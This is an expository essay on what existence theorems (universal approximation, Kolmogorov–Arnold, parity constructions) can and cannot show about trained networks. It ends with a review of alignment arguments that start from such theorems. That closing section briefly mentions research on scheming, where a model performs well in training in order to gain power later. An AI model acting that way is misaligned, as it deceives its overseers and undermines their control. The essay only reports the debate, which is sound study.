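# What existence theorems about representations can and cannot tell us about trained models

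## What an existence theorem says and what training adds

An existence theorem about neural networks proves that at least one setting of a network's weights has some stated property. Under the universal approximation theorem, the best-known example, a wide enough network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain as closely as desired. A trained model is one particular setting of the weights, which a training procedure reached from a random start using a finite set of examples. Arguments in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend) and interpretability (the study of what happens inside trained networks) often use an existence theorem to support a claim about trained models. Such arguments can be sound, but they need premises that the theorem does not supply.

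### Networks, training and representations

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers in it. Its basic part, a unit, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function. In the oldest design that function is a step: the unit outputs 1 if the total is at least zero, and 0 otherwise. A common modern choice, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, outputs the total when it is positive and 0 when it is not. Units that read the same inputs form a layer, and each layer feeds the next. In the notation of Sutherland (2025), in *Universal Approximation*, layer $k$ computes

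$$f^{(k)}(x) = \sigma_k\big(W_k f^{(k-1)}(x) + b_k\big),$$

where $W_k$ holds the weights, $b_k$ the biases and $\sigma_k$ is the nonlinear function. Layers between the input and the output are hidden layers. From here on "weights" includes the biases. An architecture fixes the number, size and wiring of the layers and leaves the weights open. Its expressivity is the set of functions that it can compute with some setting of those weights.

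Training needs more than an architecture. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list a dataset, an objective and a learning rule as the other ingredients. The objective, or loss, is a number $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ that measures how badly the network with weights $\theta$ does on the data. The usual learning rule is some form of gradient descent:

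$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta^{(t)}).$$

The starting weights $\theta^{(0)}$ are random. The gradient $\nabla \mathcal{L}$ gives, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. The rule moves every weight a little in the opposite direction, and the learning rate $\eta$ scales the move. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a random batch of examples at each step. Either way, the rule uses only the slope at the current weights. A global minimum, where the training loss is as low as it can be, may lie elsewhere, and there are usually many.

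A network's representation of an input is the pattern of activity that the input produces in the hidden units. It is distinct from the function the network computes, since two networks can give the same answer to every input but encode those inputs differently.

### A network for parity, built by hand

The parity function takes a string of bits and returns 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. It is awkward for a network because flipping any single bit changes the answer, but a small network can still compute it exactly.

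Take $n$ bits with sum $s$. Use $n$ hidden step units, connect every input to every hidden unit with weight 1, and set the biases so that unit $k$ fires when $s$ is at least $k$. Call its output $h_k$. The output of the whole network is

$$h_1 - h_2 + h_3 - h_4 + \cdots$$

If $s$ bits are on, exactly the first $s$ hidden units fire, so the sum has $s$ nonzero terms that alternate between $+1$ and $-1$. They cancel in pairs. Nothing remains when $s$ is even, and a single 1 remains when $s$ is odd. For $n = 4$ there are five cases:

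| Ones in the input | $h_1, h_2, h_3, h_4$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0 |

This is a complete existence proof, and it works for a thousand bits as well as for four. It includes no dataset, loss or starting point, so it doesn't show whether training would arrive at these weights.

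Gradient descent cannot train the network as it stands. A small change to a weight almost never changes the output of a step unit, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere and the weights don't move. Hutter makes this point about step units in general in *Introduction to Neural Network Approximation Theory*. The standard fix is to replace the step with a smooth S-shaped curve. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams did this in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (1986) and trained a network with four inputs and four hidden units on parity. After 2,825 passes through the sixteen possible inputs, it reached a solution much like the counting network above, which the researchers remarked they had not thought of before training produced it. However, the number of active hidden units matched the number of *zeros* in the input, so the trained network computed the same function using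 a different representation.

So training can find a parity network, at least for four bits and with every possible input in the training set. We know this from a training run, though, and the outcome of a run depends on details that an existence proof leaves out. Rumelhart and colleagues trained networks hundreds of times on two-bit parity, the exclusive-or function (XOR). The architecture had a perfect solution, but twice the network got stuck at a bad local minimum, a point where no small change reduces the loss, and output 0.5 for two of the four inputs. With a larger learning rate it escaped. They also pointed out that if all the weights start out equal, the hidden units receive identical corrections at every step and stay identical, so the network can never learn a task that needs them to differ, even if the architecture has a perfect solution.

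### Shalizi's ladder

How much separates "some weights compute this function" from "training will find them"? The statistician Cosma Shalizi drew up a list of the intermediate claims in a notebook entry, *Expressive Power vs. Learnability* (2024). Slightly condensed, it runs:

1. The class of functions that the architecture can compute contains the target function.
2. The class contains functions arbitrarily close to the target.
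3. The target minimises the expected loss, the average over the whole distribution of inputs.
4. As the data grow, the functions that minimise the loss on the training data converge to the target.
5. Some algorithm produces estimates that converge to the target.
6. A tractable algorithm does.
7. Gradient descent does.

The first two claims are purely mathematical claims about sets of functions, and the second is weaker. Sutherland gives the example of a function that jumps from 0 to 1 at a point. No continuous function equals it, but a steep enough ramp differs from it only on a tiny interval, so the expected loss can be as small as one likes. A claim that a close approximation exists depends on how distance is measured, and the approximation may have unrealistic requirements. Wei, Chen and Ma, in *Statistically Meaningful Approximation*, complain that constructions in this literature often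 rely on infinite precision to memorise the target's values.

Claim 3 brings in a loss and a distribution of inputs. Suppose that in four-bit parity the last bit happens always to be 0. Then the parity of the first three bits has exactly the same expected loss as the parity of all four, and no amount of data from that distribution will tell them apart. (Where the class only approximates the target, Shalizi has a parallel version of the claim: functions whose expected loss approaches the lower limit must approach the target.)

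Claim 4 concerns finite data. Suppose the training set holds twelve of the sixteen four-bit strings. A wide enough network can fit these and give any answers on the other four, so sixteen different functions have zero training loss and only one of them is parity. More data or a restriction on the class must rule out the other fifteen. Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021), in *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning*, showed that if we know only that networks approximate a function of $d$ inputs well, any method that works from sampled values needs at least on the order of $(1/\varepsilon)^d$ samples to guarantee an error below $\varepsilon$ everywhere. For ten inputs and an error of 0.1, that is ten billion samples, up to a constant factor, however quickly the networks' approximation error shrinks as they grow. This is a worst-case result over a very large class of functions, and the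 bound is much lower if a small *average* error is enough. Grohs and Voigtlaender also note that the gap does not arise for smooth functions and polynomials, where samples suffice to achieve the full theoretical rate.

Claim 5 is separate because defining a minimiser does not provide a way to compute it. In *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?*, Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2021) constructed well-behaved problems in scientific computing for which good networks provably exist but no algorithm can compute them to full accuracy. For any whole number $K$ above 2, there are cases in which no training algorithm, even a randomised one, gets $K$ digits right with probability above one half. An algorithm can get $K-1$ digits right in those cases, but there is no upper limit on the number of training samples it may need. An algorithm can get $K-2$ digits right using at most a number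 of samples fixed in advance.

A solution can also take too long to find. The four-bit parity network has 24 adjustable numbers. If each is stored in 16 bits, an algorithm that tries every setting is certain to find a solution, but there are more than $10^{115}$ settings to try. Better methods help in particular cases, but Sutherland notes that minimising the training loss is NP-hard in general (no known algorithm does it efficiently on every instance), even for a single ReLU with squared error.

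Even when a tractable learning algorithm exists, gradient descent can fail, as parity shows. Suppose the target is the parity of some unknown subset of $n$ bits. Each correctly labelled example is then a linear equation, modulo 2, in $n$ unknowns that record which bits belong to the subset. Gaussian elimination can therefore solve a thirty-bit problem from thirty linearly independent examples, and *On the Computational Landscape of Replicable Learning* (2024) treats it as a learning algorithm for exactly this task. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) tried gradient descent on the same task, using networks with one hidden layer of $10n$ ReLUs, although little more than $1.5n$ are enough to compute any such parity exactly. At around thirty bits the trained networks did no better than chance, because the gradient is nearly the same whichever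 subset is the target. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, treat this as a fact that any account of why training succeeds must accommodate. The task is hard because the subset is unknown. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues stress that a parity fixed in advance is a different and much easier problem, so it would be too strong to say that networks cannot learn parity.

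The order of the ladder is not strictly logical, because claim 4 is about *all* minimisers of the training loss and can fail while claim 7 holds. In the example with twelve training strings, gradient descent might reliably arrive at parity rather than at one of the fifteen impostors. This tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well is the implicit bias of the training procedure. It can make training work better than the statistics of the function class would suggest, but it can also favour an impostor.

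According to Simon and colleagues, researchers first studied expressivity, then asked when learning from finite samples generalises, and have since moved from the mathematical study of what is possible to measuring and predicting what training does. *Mind The Gap* (2025) uses the term *expressivity-trainability gap* for cases where researchers can write a solution directly into the weights but ordinary training fails to find it.

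### Five kinds of theorem

Existence theorems are one of several kinds of result that people apply to trained models. The kinds differ in whether the result holds for at least one setting of the weights, for every setting, or for the settings that training reaches.

| Kind | Form | Further premise for a trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Some setting of the weights has property P | Training reaches a setting with P |
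| Impossibility | No setting of this architecture's weights has P | None, if the model has that architecture |
| Necessity | Every system with behaviour B has P | The model has behaviour B |
| Learnability | The weights that a stated training procedure reaches have P | The actual training matches the stated procedure |
| Uniqueness | All solutions agree up to a stated change | The model is a solution in the theorem's sense |

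An existence theorem by itself can refute a claim that something is impossible. The construction above, for example, shows that networks with one hidden layer can compute parity. Any further conclusion about a trained model has to come from the ladder or from examining the model.

Impossibility theorems apply directly to trained models. For example, a single unit with a step activation cannot compute XOR. Let the weights be $w_1$ and $w_2$ and the bias $b$. The unit must stay off for input 00, so $b < 0$. It must fire for 10 and for 01, so $w_1 + b \geq 0$ and $w_2 + b \geq 0$. Adding these two gives $w_1 + w_2 + b \geq -b > 0$, so the unit also fires for 11, where it should stay off. No dataset or optimiser can change this, because the proof covers every value the weights could take. However, it covers only this architecture. The network can compute XOR if we add one hidden unit that fires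 when both inputs are on and suppresses the output.

A small necessity result holds for any network whose output depends on the input only through one hidden layer. If the network computes parity, an odd string and an even string must produce different hidden activity, since otherwise the output would be the same for both. This lets us infer something about the network's representation from its behaviour, however it was trained. The harder task is establishing that the network computes parity, because there are over a billion thirty-bit strings, so in practice one checks a sample and infers the rest. Even then, the result shows only that the hidden layer must separate odd strings from even strings, which it can do without counting anything.

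Learnability theorems are the most direct of the five kinds because they are about the trained weights themselves, but they usually come with the most conditions. *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima for Generalizable Deep Neural Networks* (2019) proves that gradient descent can efficiently train deep networks whose number of weights grows roughly in proportion to the number of training examples. Earlier guarantees had required networks far larger than the dataset. Reaching a global minimum of the training loss still doesn't show that a network has learned the right function, because other functions can fit the same training data. *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn a Class of Teacher Models* (2026) gives a guarantee for transformers, the architecture behind current language models, that covers one class of target functions.

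A uniqueness theorem holds "up to a stated change", and its meaning depends almost entirely on what that change is. Compare the hand-built parity network, which counts ones, with a network that counts zeros, as the 1986 one did. Let unit $k$ of the second network fire when at least $k$ of the $n$ bits are 0, and call its output $z_k$. Then $z_k = 1 - h_{n-k+1}$, so each unit of one network is a unit of the other with on and off exchanged. The two networks count as one solution if the permitted changes are reordering the hidden units and exchanging on with off, but as two if only reordering is permitted. A theorem that all parity networks are equivalent up to reordering would therefore be false.

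*Differentiable Horn Programs* (2026) proves that a certain architecture can exactly carry out sets of if-then rules for a bounded number of steps, but warns explicitly that the theorem does not show that gradient descent reaches the weights constructed in the proof. In the experiments, gradient descent ended far from them. Distance alone proves little, because renumbering a network's hidden units can move its weights a long way without changing what it does. A more telling measurement was how closely the trained weights lined up with the conditions of each rule. For a rule with $k$ conditions, the constructed weights would have scored $k$, but the trained weights never scored above 2. The paper tentatively suggests that training had spread the rules across many weights, in a form that the existence proof gave no reason to expect.

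## Universal approximation and the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem

Universal approximation comes in several versions, which differ in what they assume about the hidden units. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved one for sigmoidal units, whose output tends to 0 for very negative totals and to 1 for very positive ones. Let $\sigma$ be any continuous function of this kind, and let $f$ be any continuous function of $n$ inputs that each lie between 0 and 1. For every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a network with one hidden layer,

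$$G(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \alpha_j\, \sigma(w_j \cdot x + b_j),$$

that differs from $f$ by less than $\varepsilon$ at every input. The theorem puts no limit on the number of hidden units $N$ or on the size of the weights. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, extended the targets to all Borel measurable functions, a class that includes functions with jumps.

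Leshno and colleagues gave the exact condition on the activation function in 1993. Networks with one hidden layer and a continuous activation can approximate every continuous function on the cube if and only if the activation is not a polynomial (as stated in Mukherjee and Talukdar, 2026, *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks*). It is easy to see why a polynomial activation fails. If $\sigma$ is a polynomial of degree 3, every such network computes a polynomial of degree at most 3, however wide it is.

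Cybenko's proof shows that an approximating network exists, but it doesn't give the weights or the number of units. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the networks could not get close to some continuous function on the unit cube. Then, by a standard theorem of functional analysis, there is a nonzero signed measure (a way of assigning positive and negative weight to parts of the cube) against which every possible hidden unit integrates to zero. As a unit's weights are scaled up, its curve approaches a step, so the measure must assign zero to the part of the cube on either side of any flat cut. This forces the measure's Fourier transform to be zero, so the measure itself must be zero, which contradicts the assumption.

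Classification needs a further argument because a continuous network cannot exactly match a function that jumps where the class label changes. Cybenko showed that a network can still classify all but an arbitrarily small fraction of the cube correctly, but pointed out that this result does not guarantee where the errors are. For a single closed region, a separate construction confines the errors to a thin layer just outside the region.

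### A proof by steps

With one input there is a proof that does give the weights. Let $g$ be a function on the interval from 0 to 1 whose slope is never steeper than $M$. Take $N$ step units, where $N$ is $M/\varepsilon$ rounded up, and let unit $i$ switch on when $x$ reaches $b_i = i/N$, for $i = 0, 1, \ldots, N-1$. Give the first unit the output weight $g(0)$ and every later unit the weight $g(b_i) - g(b_{i-1})$. If $b_k$ is the last threshold that $x$ has passed, the output is

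$$g(0) + \big(g(b_1) - g(0)\big) + \cdots + \big(g(b_k) - g(b_{k-1})\big) = g(b_k).$$

Since $x$ is at most $1/N$ beyond $b_k$, the target has changed by at most $M/N \leq \varepsilon$ since that threshold.

For $g(x) = x^2$ the slope is at most 2, so keeping the error within 0.1 takes 20 units. At $x = 0.52$ the eleven units with thresholds from 0 to 0.50 are on, and the network outputs 0.25 where the true value is 0.2704. The largest error, 0.0975, is at $x = 1$. Sutherland notes that adding a threshold only where the function has changed by $\varepsilon$ can save units. For $x^2$ the thresholds are then where the function passes 0.1, 0.2 and so on, and ten units are enough.

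This network is a lookup table. Its output weights are differences between values of $g$, so whoever builds it must already know the function it is supposed to compute, whereas training uses only examples of that function.

With more inputs the table becomes a grid. Choose a spacing $\delta$ small enough that the target changes by at most $\varepsilon$ within a cell, and build a ReLU network with two hidden layers that detects which cell the input is in. The number of units is of the order of $(1/\delta)^d$ for $d$ inputs. At the spacing of the example above, $\delta = 0.05$, the cells number:

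| Inputs | Cells |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20 |
| 2 | 400 |
| 3 | 8,000 |
| 10 | about $10^{13}$ |
| 784 (a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels) | about $10^{1020}$ |

According to Sutherland, exponential growth is unavoidable if the network must be able to approximate any continuous function. The grid network also needs very large weights, and it keeps only the average error small.

Some existence theorems guarantee smaller networks, but for narrower classes of targets. In 1993 Barron proved one for functions whose Fourier transform falls off fast enough to give a finite "Barron norm" $\|f\|_B$. On a ball of radius $r$, a network with about $m$ sigmoidal units can approximate such a function with a mean squared error of at most $4r^2\|f\|_B^2/m$. With $r = 1$ and a norm of 5, ten thousand units guarantee a root-mean-square error of at most 0.1, regardless of the number of inputs. However, *Approximation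 is expensive, but the lunch is cheap* points out that the norm itself can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. For functions of bit strings, Sutherland cites the result that if a program can compute the function in at most $T$ steps, so can a network of size on the order of $T^2$, which is far more realistic than the size of the grid.

### What universality leaves unexplained

Polynomials are universal approximators too. Weierstrass proved this in 1885 for functions on an interval, and Stone's later generalisation covers polynomials and neural networks with the same argument. It requires a class of continuous functions that is closed under sums, multiples and products. For each input, some function in the class must be nonzero there, and for any two inputs, some function must give them different values. Polynomials meet these conditions. So do networks with exponential units, because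 the product of two units is another unit:

$$e^{w \cdot x}\, e^{w' \cdot x} = e^{(w + w') \cdot x}.$$

To get from there to sigmoidal units, one approximates each exponential by a sum of sigmoids.

*Approximation is expensive* adds Gaussian processes (a kernel method, which predicts from similarities between inputs) and lookup tables to the list of universal approximators, and Sutherland adds decision trees. Sutherland remarks that some network approximates the function that gives the next bit of a very smart person's reply to any text of up to 128,000 bytes, and so does some enormous decision tree. Universality can't explain why networks do better than these other methods on images or language, because the other methods are universal too.

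Universality can even make learning harder to explain, because a universal class always contains functions that fit the training examples but are wrong elsewhere, like the fifteen that matched parity on twelve strings. Sutherland concludes that, for yes-or-no classifiers, no fixed number of examples can guarantee good learning of a universal class under every distribution of data.

The condition on the activation function also doesn't predict what will train. Step units are universal when error is averaged, but gradient descent can't train them. Polynomial units fail the condition, yet Khalfaoui-Hassani and Kesselheim (2025), in *Polynomial, Trigonometric, and Tropical Activations*, used them to train the language model GPT-2 and the image classifier ConvNeXt. They made the polynomials' coefficients trainable and chose starting values that kept signals from growing or shrinking across layers.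 This doesn't contradict the theorem of Leshno and colleagues, which assumes fixed depth and unlimited width. Polynomial units are also universal when width is fixed and depth is unlimited.

*Approximation is expensive* argues that an explanation of why networks do well must consider the functions they are meant to approximate. Many real-world functions are smooth and can be broken into successive simpler steps. Deep networks can express some such functions with exponentially fewer units than shallow ones, but this expressivity result doesn't show that training will find those representations.

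### The Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem

In 1900 David Hilbert conjectured that some continuous functions of three variables cannot be built by combining continuous functions of two. Vladimir Arnold refuted this in 1957, and Andrei Kolmogorov went further the same year. He proved that functions of *one* variable, together with addition, are enough. Every continuous function of $n$ inputs between 0 and 1 has the form

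$$f(x_1, \ldots, x_n) = \sum_{q=1}^{2n+1} \Phi_q\!\left(\sum_{p=1}^{n} \varphi_{q,p}(x_p)\right),$$

with all the functions on the right continuous. This is an exact equality. The inner functions $\varphi_{q,p}$ depend only on $n$ and serve for every target, and only the outer functions $\Phi_q$ depend on $f$.

For $n = 2$ there are five outer functions and ten inner ones, two inside each outer function. In general there are $2n+1$ outer and $2n^2+n$ inner functions, so ten inputs require 21 outer and 210 inner functions, compared with the grid's $10^{13}$ cells. Noorizadegan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe later reductions in *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*. Lorentz showed that a single outer function can replace all $2n+1$, and Sprecher generated all the inner functions by shifting and scaling a single one. Sternfeld showed that the sum needs at least $2n+1$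 terms.

Some functions have simple representations of this kind. For example, the product of two inputs is $(x_1+x_2)^2/4 - (x_1-x_2)^2/4$, which needs only two terms and uses only smooth functions. The theorem is surprising because the same ten inner functions work for every continuous function of two variables.

They do this by encoding position. Dividing each side of the unit square into ten short intervals with narrow gaps between them gives 100 small boxes. The first inner function takes the constant values 0 to 9 on its ten intervals, and the second takes the values 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 90. Their sum is then a number from 0 to 99 that identifies the box, and the outer function can assign to each number the value of $f$ somewhere in that box. Inside the gaps, however, the inner functions have to rise from one value to the next, so their sum no longer reliably identifies the position.

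Kůrková (1991), in *Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Relevant*, explains how the number $2n+1$ comes from the need to cover the gaps between the grid's boxes. The proof uses $2n+1$ copies of the grid, shifted so that each coordinate of a point falls into a gap in at most one copy. A point in the square has two coordinates, so at least three of the five copies have it in a box. With $n$ coordinates, at most $n$ copies miss the point, so a majority always have it in a box.

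A fixed grid gives only an approximation. To make the representation exact, Kolmogorov replaced every step of the inner functions with smaller steps and repeated this indefinitely. The limit is a strictly increasing function with a fractal graph.

A cleverer proof could avoid only some of the roughness. Noorizadegan and colleagues report that Fridman found inner functions of bounded steepness, but that Vitushkin and Henkin proved that inner functions that work for every target cannot all have continuous derivatives. Vitushkin had shown in 1954 that some functions of several variables cannot be written as combinations of differentiable functions of one variable. These results mean that not every continuous function has an exact, smooth representation, but they don't rule out smooth representations of particular functions, such as the product above, or smooth approximations of all continuous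 functions.

### Irrelevant or relevant?

Robert Hecht-Nielsen proposed in 1987 that Kolmogorov's theorem could provide a foundation for neural networks with several layers. Girosi and Poggio (1989) replied in the subtitle of *Representation Properties of Networks* that the theorem "is irrelevant". Poggio and Girosi's longer memo from the same year, *A Theory of Networks for Approximation and Learning*, gives two reasons. First, a network that learns from examples needs smooth units, which the theorem does not guarantee. Without them, small changes or noise in the input can cause large changes in the output, and the network won't generalise. Second, the network needs a fixed form with adjustable parameters. Kolmogorov's outer functions have no such form, and describing one takes at least as many bits as describing $f$.

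Two years later, Kůrková answered both objections by giving up exactness. Such fractal functions are limits of smooth ones, so one can stop the construction after finitely many rounds and build each staircase from ordinary sigmoidal units. The resulting functions have adjustable parameters and are smooth if the units are. Kůrková acknowledged that other researchers had already proved universal approximation with fewer layers, but argued that their indirect proofs gave little insight into how to construct the network. The direct construction also gives the number of units needed in the two hidden layers, about $nm(m+1)$ and $m^2(m+1)^n$ respectively, where $m$ grows with the accuracy required and with how fast the target varies.

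The second count grows exponentially with the number of inputs, $n$. With ten inputs and $m = 21$, it is about $10^{16}$ units, so Kolmogorov's formula is no longer compact when built from ordinary units. Both sides were right about the claim they addressed, since the exact theorem is no use as a design for a learning network, and its proof can be adapted into a universal approximation theorem.

### Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

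The theorem returned to prominence in 2024, when Ziming Liu and colleagues introduced Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, or KANs. An ordinary network puts an adjustable number on each connection and a fixed nonlinear function in each unit. A KAN puts an adjustable function of one variable on each connection, and its units only add. One layer computes

$$y_q = \sum_p \varphi_{q,p}(x_p).$$

The functions are usually splines, smooth curves made of polynomial pieces joined at grid points, and training adjusts their coefficients.

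Kolmogorov's formula has the structure of a two-layer KAN, but Noorizadegan and colleagues list several ways KANs differ from it. Training fits a KAN's inner functions to each target, whereas the theorem uses the same inner functions for every target. KANs use smooth splines, but the theorem's inner functions cannot be smooth. KANs also don't enforce the conditions that keep the codes for different boxes apart, and they can have any width and any number of layers.

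The additional layers help with smoothness. Liu and colleagues gave the example

$$\exp\big(\sin(x_1^2+x_2^2) + \sin(x_3^2+x_4^2)\big),$$

which a KAN with three layers can represent using smooth functions throughout, while there may be no such representation with two. Wang (2026), in *Singularity Formation*, a thesis by one of the inventors of KANs, describes what happened when they trained both on a rescaled version of this function. The network with two layers learned highly oscillatory functions. The one with three learned smooth ones, reached a lower loss and had a smaller gap between its training and test errors. So a network with the theorem's depth did worse in training than one that departed from it.

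KANs have their own approximation theorem, which applies only when the target is *exactly* a KAN with smooth enough functions. In the usual cubic case, splines with $G$ grid intervals then approximate the target with an error bound proportional to $G^{-4}$, so doubling the grid divides the bound by 16, whatever the number of inputs. But the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem does not guarantee that such a smooth representation exists, and the constant in the bound depends on the representation and may depend on the number of inputs. Pozdnyakov and Schwaller (2025), in *Lookup multivariate Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, observe that many of the original KAN tests used targets with known, reasonably smooth formulas of the form this approximation theorem assumes.

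Interpretability doesn't follow from the theorem either. Its inner functions are the same for every target, so plotting them would reveal nothing about $f$, and the outer functions are as complicated as $f$. Interpreting a KAN by plotting its functions depends on training having found a few simple ones. Wang makes the interpretability claim for "simple symbolic tasks", where a short formula exists.

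Noorizadegan and colleagues collected 26 comparisons of KANs with ordinary networks on differential equations, and 21 favoured the KAN variant. But all 26 used plain ordinary networks as the baseline, while many of the KANs had specialised basis functions. Studies that emphasise fairness often contradict one another. One found KANs ahead on symbolic formulas, and another found a tie on differential equations. KANs also tend to take longer per training step, and in one comparison they did no better than ordinary networks, and sometimes worse, on targets that weren't smooth.

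Pozdnyakov and Schwaller chose tasks with no known smooth formula and compared networks at equal accuracy. Their KANs needed up to 6 times fewer arithmetic operations than ordinary networks to approximate general functions, and 1.7 times fewer when built into an image classifier for the ImageNet dataset. This is good evidence for their design, but the design departs further from Kolmogorov's. It uses functions of two variables, because a function of one variable with very many parameters can oscillate too fast to train reliably. The reduction in operations comes from storing the functions as lookup tables, so that extra parameters add almost no computation when the network is used. Operation counts somewhat overstate the design's advantage, because a layer needs only twice the operations of an ordinary linear layer of the same shape but ran about eight times slower on a current graphics processor.

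Mukherjee and Talukdar say that the two architectures' approximation rates and parameter efficiency still need a rigorous theoretical comparison.

### Can gradient flow use a compact representation?

Kolmogorov's formula suggests that a few well-chosen parts can represent any continuous function. Maiorov and Pinkus (1999) proved a version of this for neural networks, showing that a network of fixed size with a specially designed sigmoidal activation can approximate every continuous function to any accuracy. For two inputs, the network has 90 units in the first hidden layer and 15 in the second. In *Learnability of high-dimensional targets by two-parameter models and gradient flow*, Yarotsky (2024) asked whether training could ever take advantage of such a small, fixed size.

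In this setting, a target is a point $f$ in a $d$-dimensional space, such as the list of coefficients of a linear function. A model is a smooth map $\Phi$ that turns a vector $w$ of $W$ parameters into a point in the same space. Training starts at $w = 0$ and follows gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on the loss $\frac{1}{2}\|f - \Phi(w)\|^2$. If $W$ is at least $d$, a simple linear model learns every target, so the question is what happens when $W$ is smaller.

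One of Yarotsky's examples is the model $\Phi(w) = (\sin w, \sin \sqrt{2}\,w)$, which has one parameter and two output dimensions. As $w$ runs over all real numbers, the output comes arbitrarily close to every point of a square, so one parameter is enough to approximate any target in it. For the target $(0.5, -0.5)$, setting $w = 2.6$ gives about $(0.516, -0.510)$, which is within 0.02 of the target. But gradient flow starting at $w = 0$ moves away from 2.6 and stops at a local minimum near $w = -0.07$, having reduced the distance to the target from 0.71 to 0.70. Yarotsky proves that gradient flow gets stuck like this for all but a negligible set of targets.

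No smooth map with one parameter can do much better, because $w$ can only move in one direction along a curve. But for any probability distribution over targets in any finite number of dimensions, and any $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a smooth map with two parameters from which gradient flow learns a randomly drawn target with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$.

The construction resembles Kolmogorov's. It divides the space of targets into boxes separated by thin gaps, then divides each box again, and so on. One parameter increases throughout training and moves the model through the levels of this hierarchy, while the other determines which box it enters. At each level, the flow improves the match in one coordinate and slightly worsens it in another. The flow may get stuck for targets in the gaps, but the gaps can be made as thin as one likes.

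Yarotsky also proves that the unlearnable targets can't be eliminated. Whenever $W < d$, they are dense, meaning that there is one arbitrarily close to every target. For two parameters and three dimensions, the argument uses the targets on the surface of a small sphere. After any given training time, the two parameter values vary continuously with the target. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, any continuous map from a sphere to a plane sends some two opposite points to the same place. Two opposite targets therefore have the same parameters and the same output, which must be at least a radius away from one of them. Since this holds at every training time, training cannot succeed for every target on the sphere. The sphere can be centered on any target and made as small as we like, so the unlearnable targets are dense.

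This is compatible with the high probability of success because a dense set can have probability zero. The rational numbers are dense, for example, but a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 has probability zero of being rational. The learnable targets, by contrast, are not dense under a mild condition on the model at its starting point, because there is a ball of targets that training never reaches.

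The two-parameter model is also unlike anything people train. Its map has infinitely many levels, and building it requires knowing the distribution of targets in advance. Yarotsky proves that if $W < d$ and the map can be written as a formula using arithmetic, exponentials, logarithms and sines of bounded quantities, the learnable targets have zero volume. He conjectures that allowing sines of unbounded quantities would not help.

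## Alignment and interpretability arguments that start from existence

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often people reason from an existence theorem to a claim about trained models. The five texts discussed here are a selective sample. Some are prominent in debates about AI risk, and the others make this inference easy to see.

A post on the forum LessWrong offers an existence proof for an aligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people that brings about what they want. Yao (2025) argues nearly the opposite in *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators*. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) consider networks that learn to run their own optimisation process. Carlsmith (2023) asks in *Scheming AIs* whether a model might perform well in training to gain power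 later. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) attack one of the main reasons for expecting such behaviour.

| Text | What exists | Conclusion | Does the argument survive without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong post | A lookup table that outputs any chosen instructions | An aligned superintelligence is possible | Yes, in a weaker form: a capable system could refrain from acting |
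| Yao | Networks that approximate unstable functions | Every useful network is full of catastrophic failures | Only as a weaker claim, based on tests of trained networks |
| Hubinger and colleagues | Hand-built planners, learned optimisers, human brains | Training could produce a model that is itself an optimiser | Mostly, because separate arguments concern the task and the training |
| Carlsmith | Very many goals that would motivate scheming | Scheming deserves substantial probability | Partly, because other arguments follow the path of training |
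| Belrose and Pope | Networks that fit the training data and fail on new data | Training strongly favours networks that generalise | Partly, because ordinary networks' test results also support it |

Interpretability researchers also have to get from showing that a representation can exist to showing that a trained model has it. They face this step when they argue from the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem to readable networks, from the possibility of superposition (storing more features than a layer has units) to its presence in a trained model, or from theorems about natural abstractions to the concepts a model has learned.

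### A lookup table as a superintelligence

A lookup table lists an output for every possible input. In outline, the LessWrong argument runs:

1. People could bring about only finitely many states of the world, because a list of instructions of bounded length describes how to reach each one.
2. Under any given ranking, one of these states is the best (or ties for best).
3. Some lookup table outputs the instructions that lead to that state.
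4. A finite circuit of logic gates can implement any finite table, so the table is a possible computer program.
5. The program achieves an outcome at least as good as any that people could achieve, so it is an aligned superintelligence.

Whoever fills in the table must already know the right outputs, as with the network of step units that copies a known function. Even for inputs of only 1,000 bits, the table has about $10^{301}$ rows. The post's author accepts that the table is a mathematical object that no one plans to build. When a commenter objected that a real machine gives off heat and must answer in time, the author replied that a mathematical object has, in effect, unlimited speed.

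A more damaging objection concerns step 5. The table is not shown to be a superintelligence just by being a program, even though a superintelligence is presumably a program too. The author answered that any computation that achieves the best possible outcome deserves the name. The commenter replied with a parody: suppose some method achieves the best outcome, call it a superintelligence, and the proof is complete. If one fixed list of instructions leads to the best state, the table can ignore its input, and a text file containing that list would count as a superintelligence under the author's definition.

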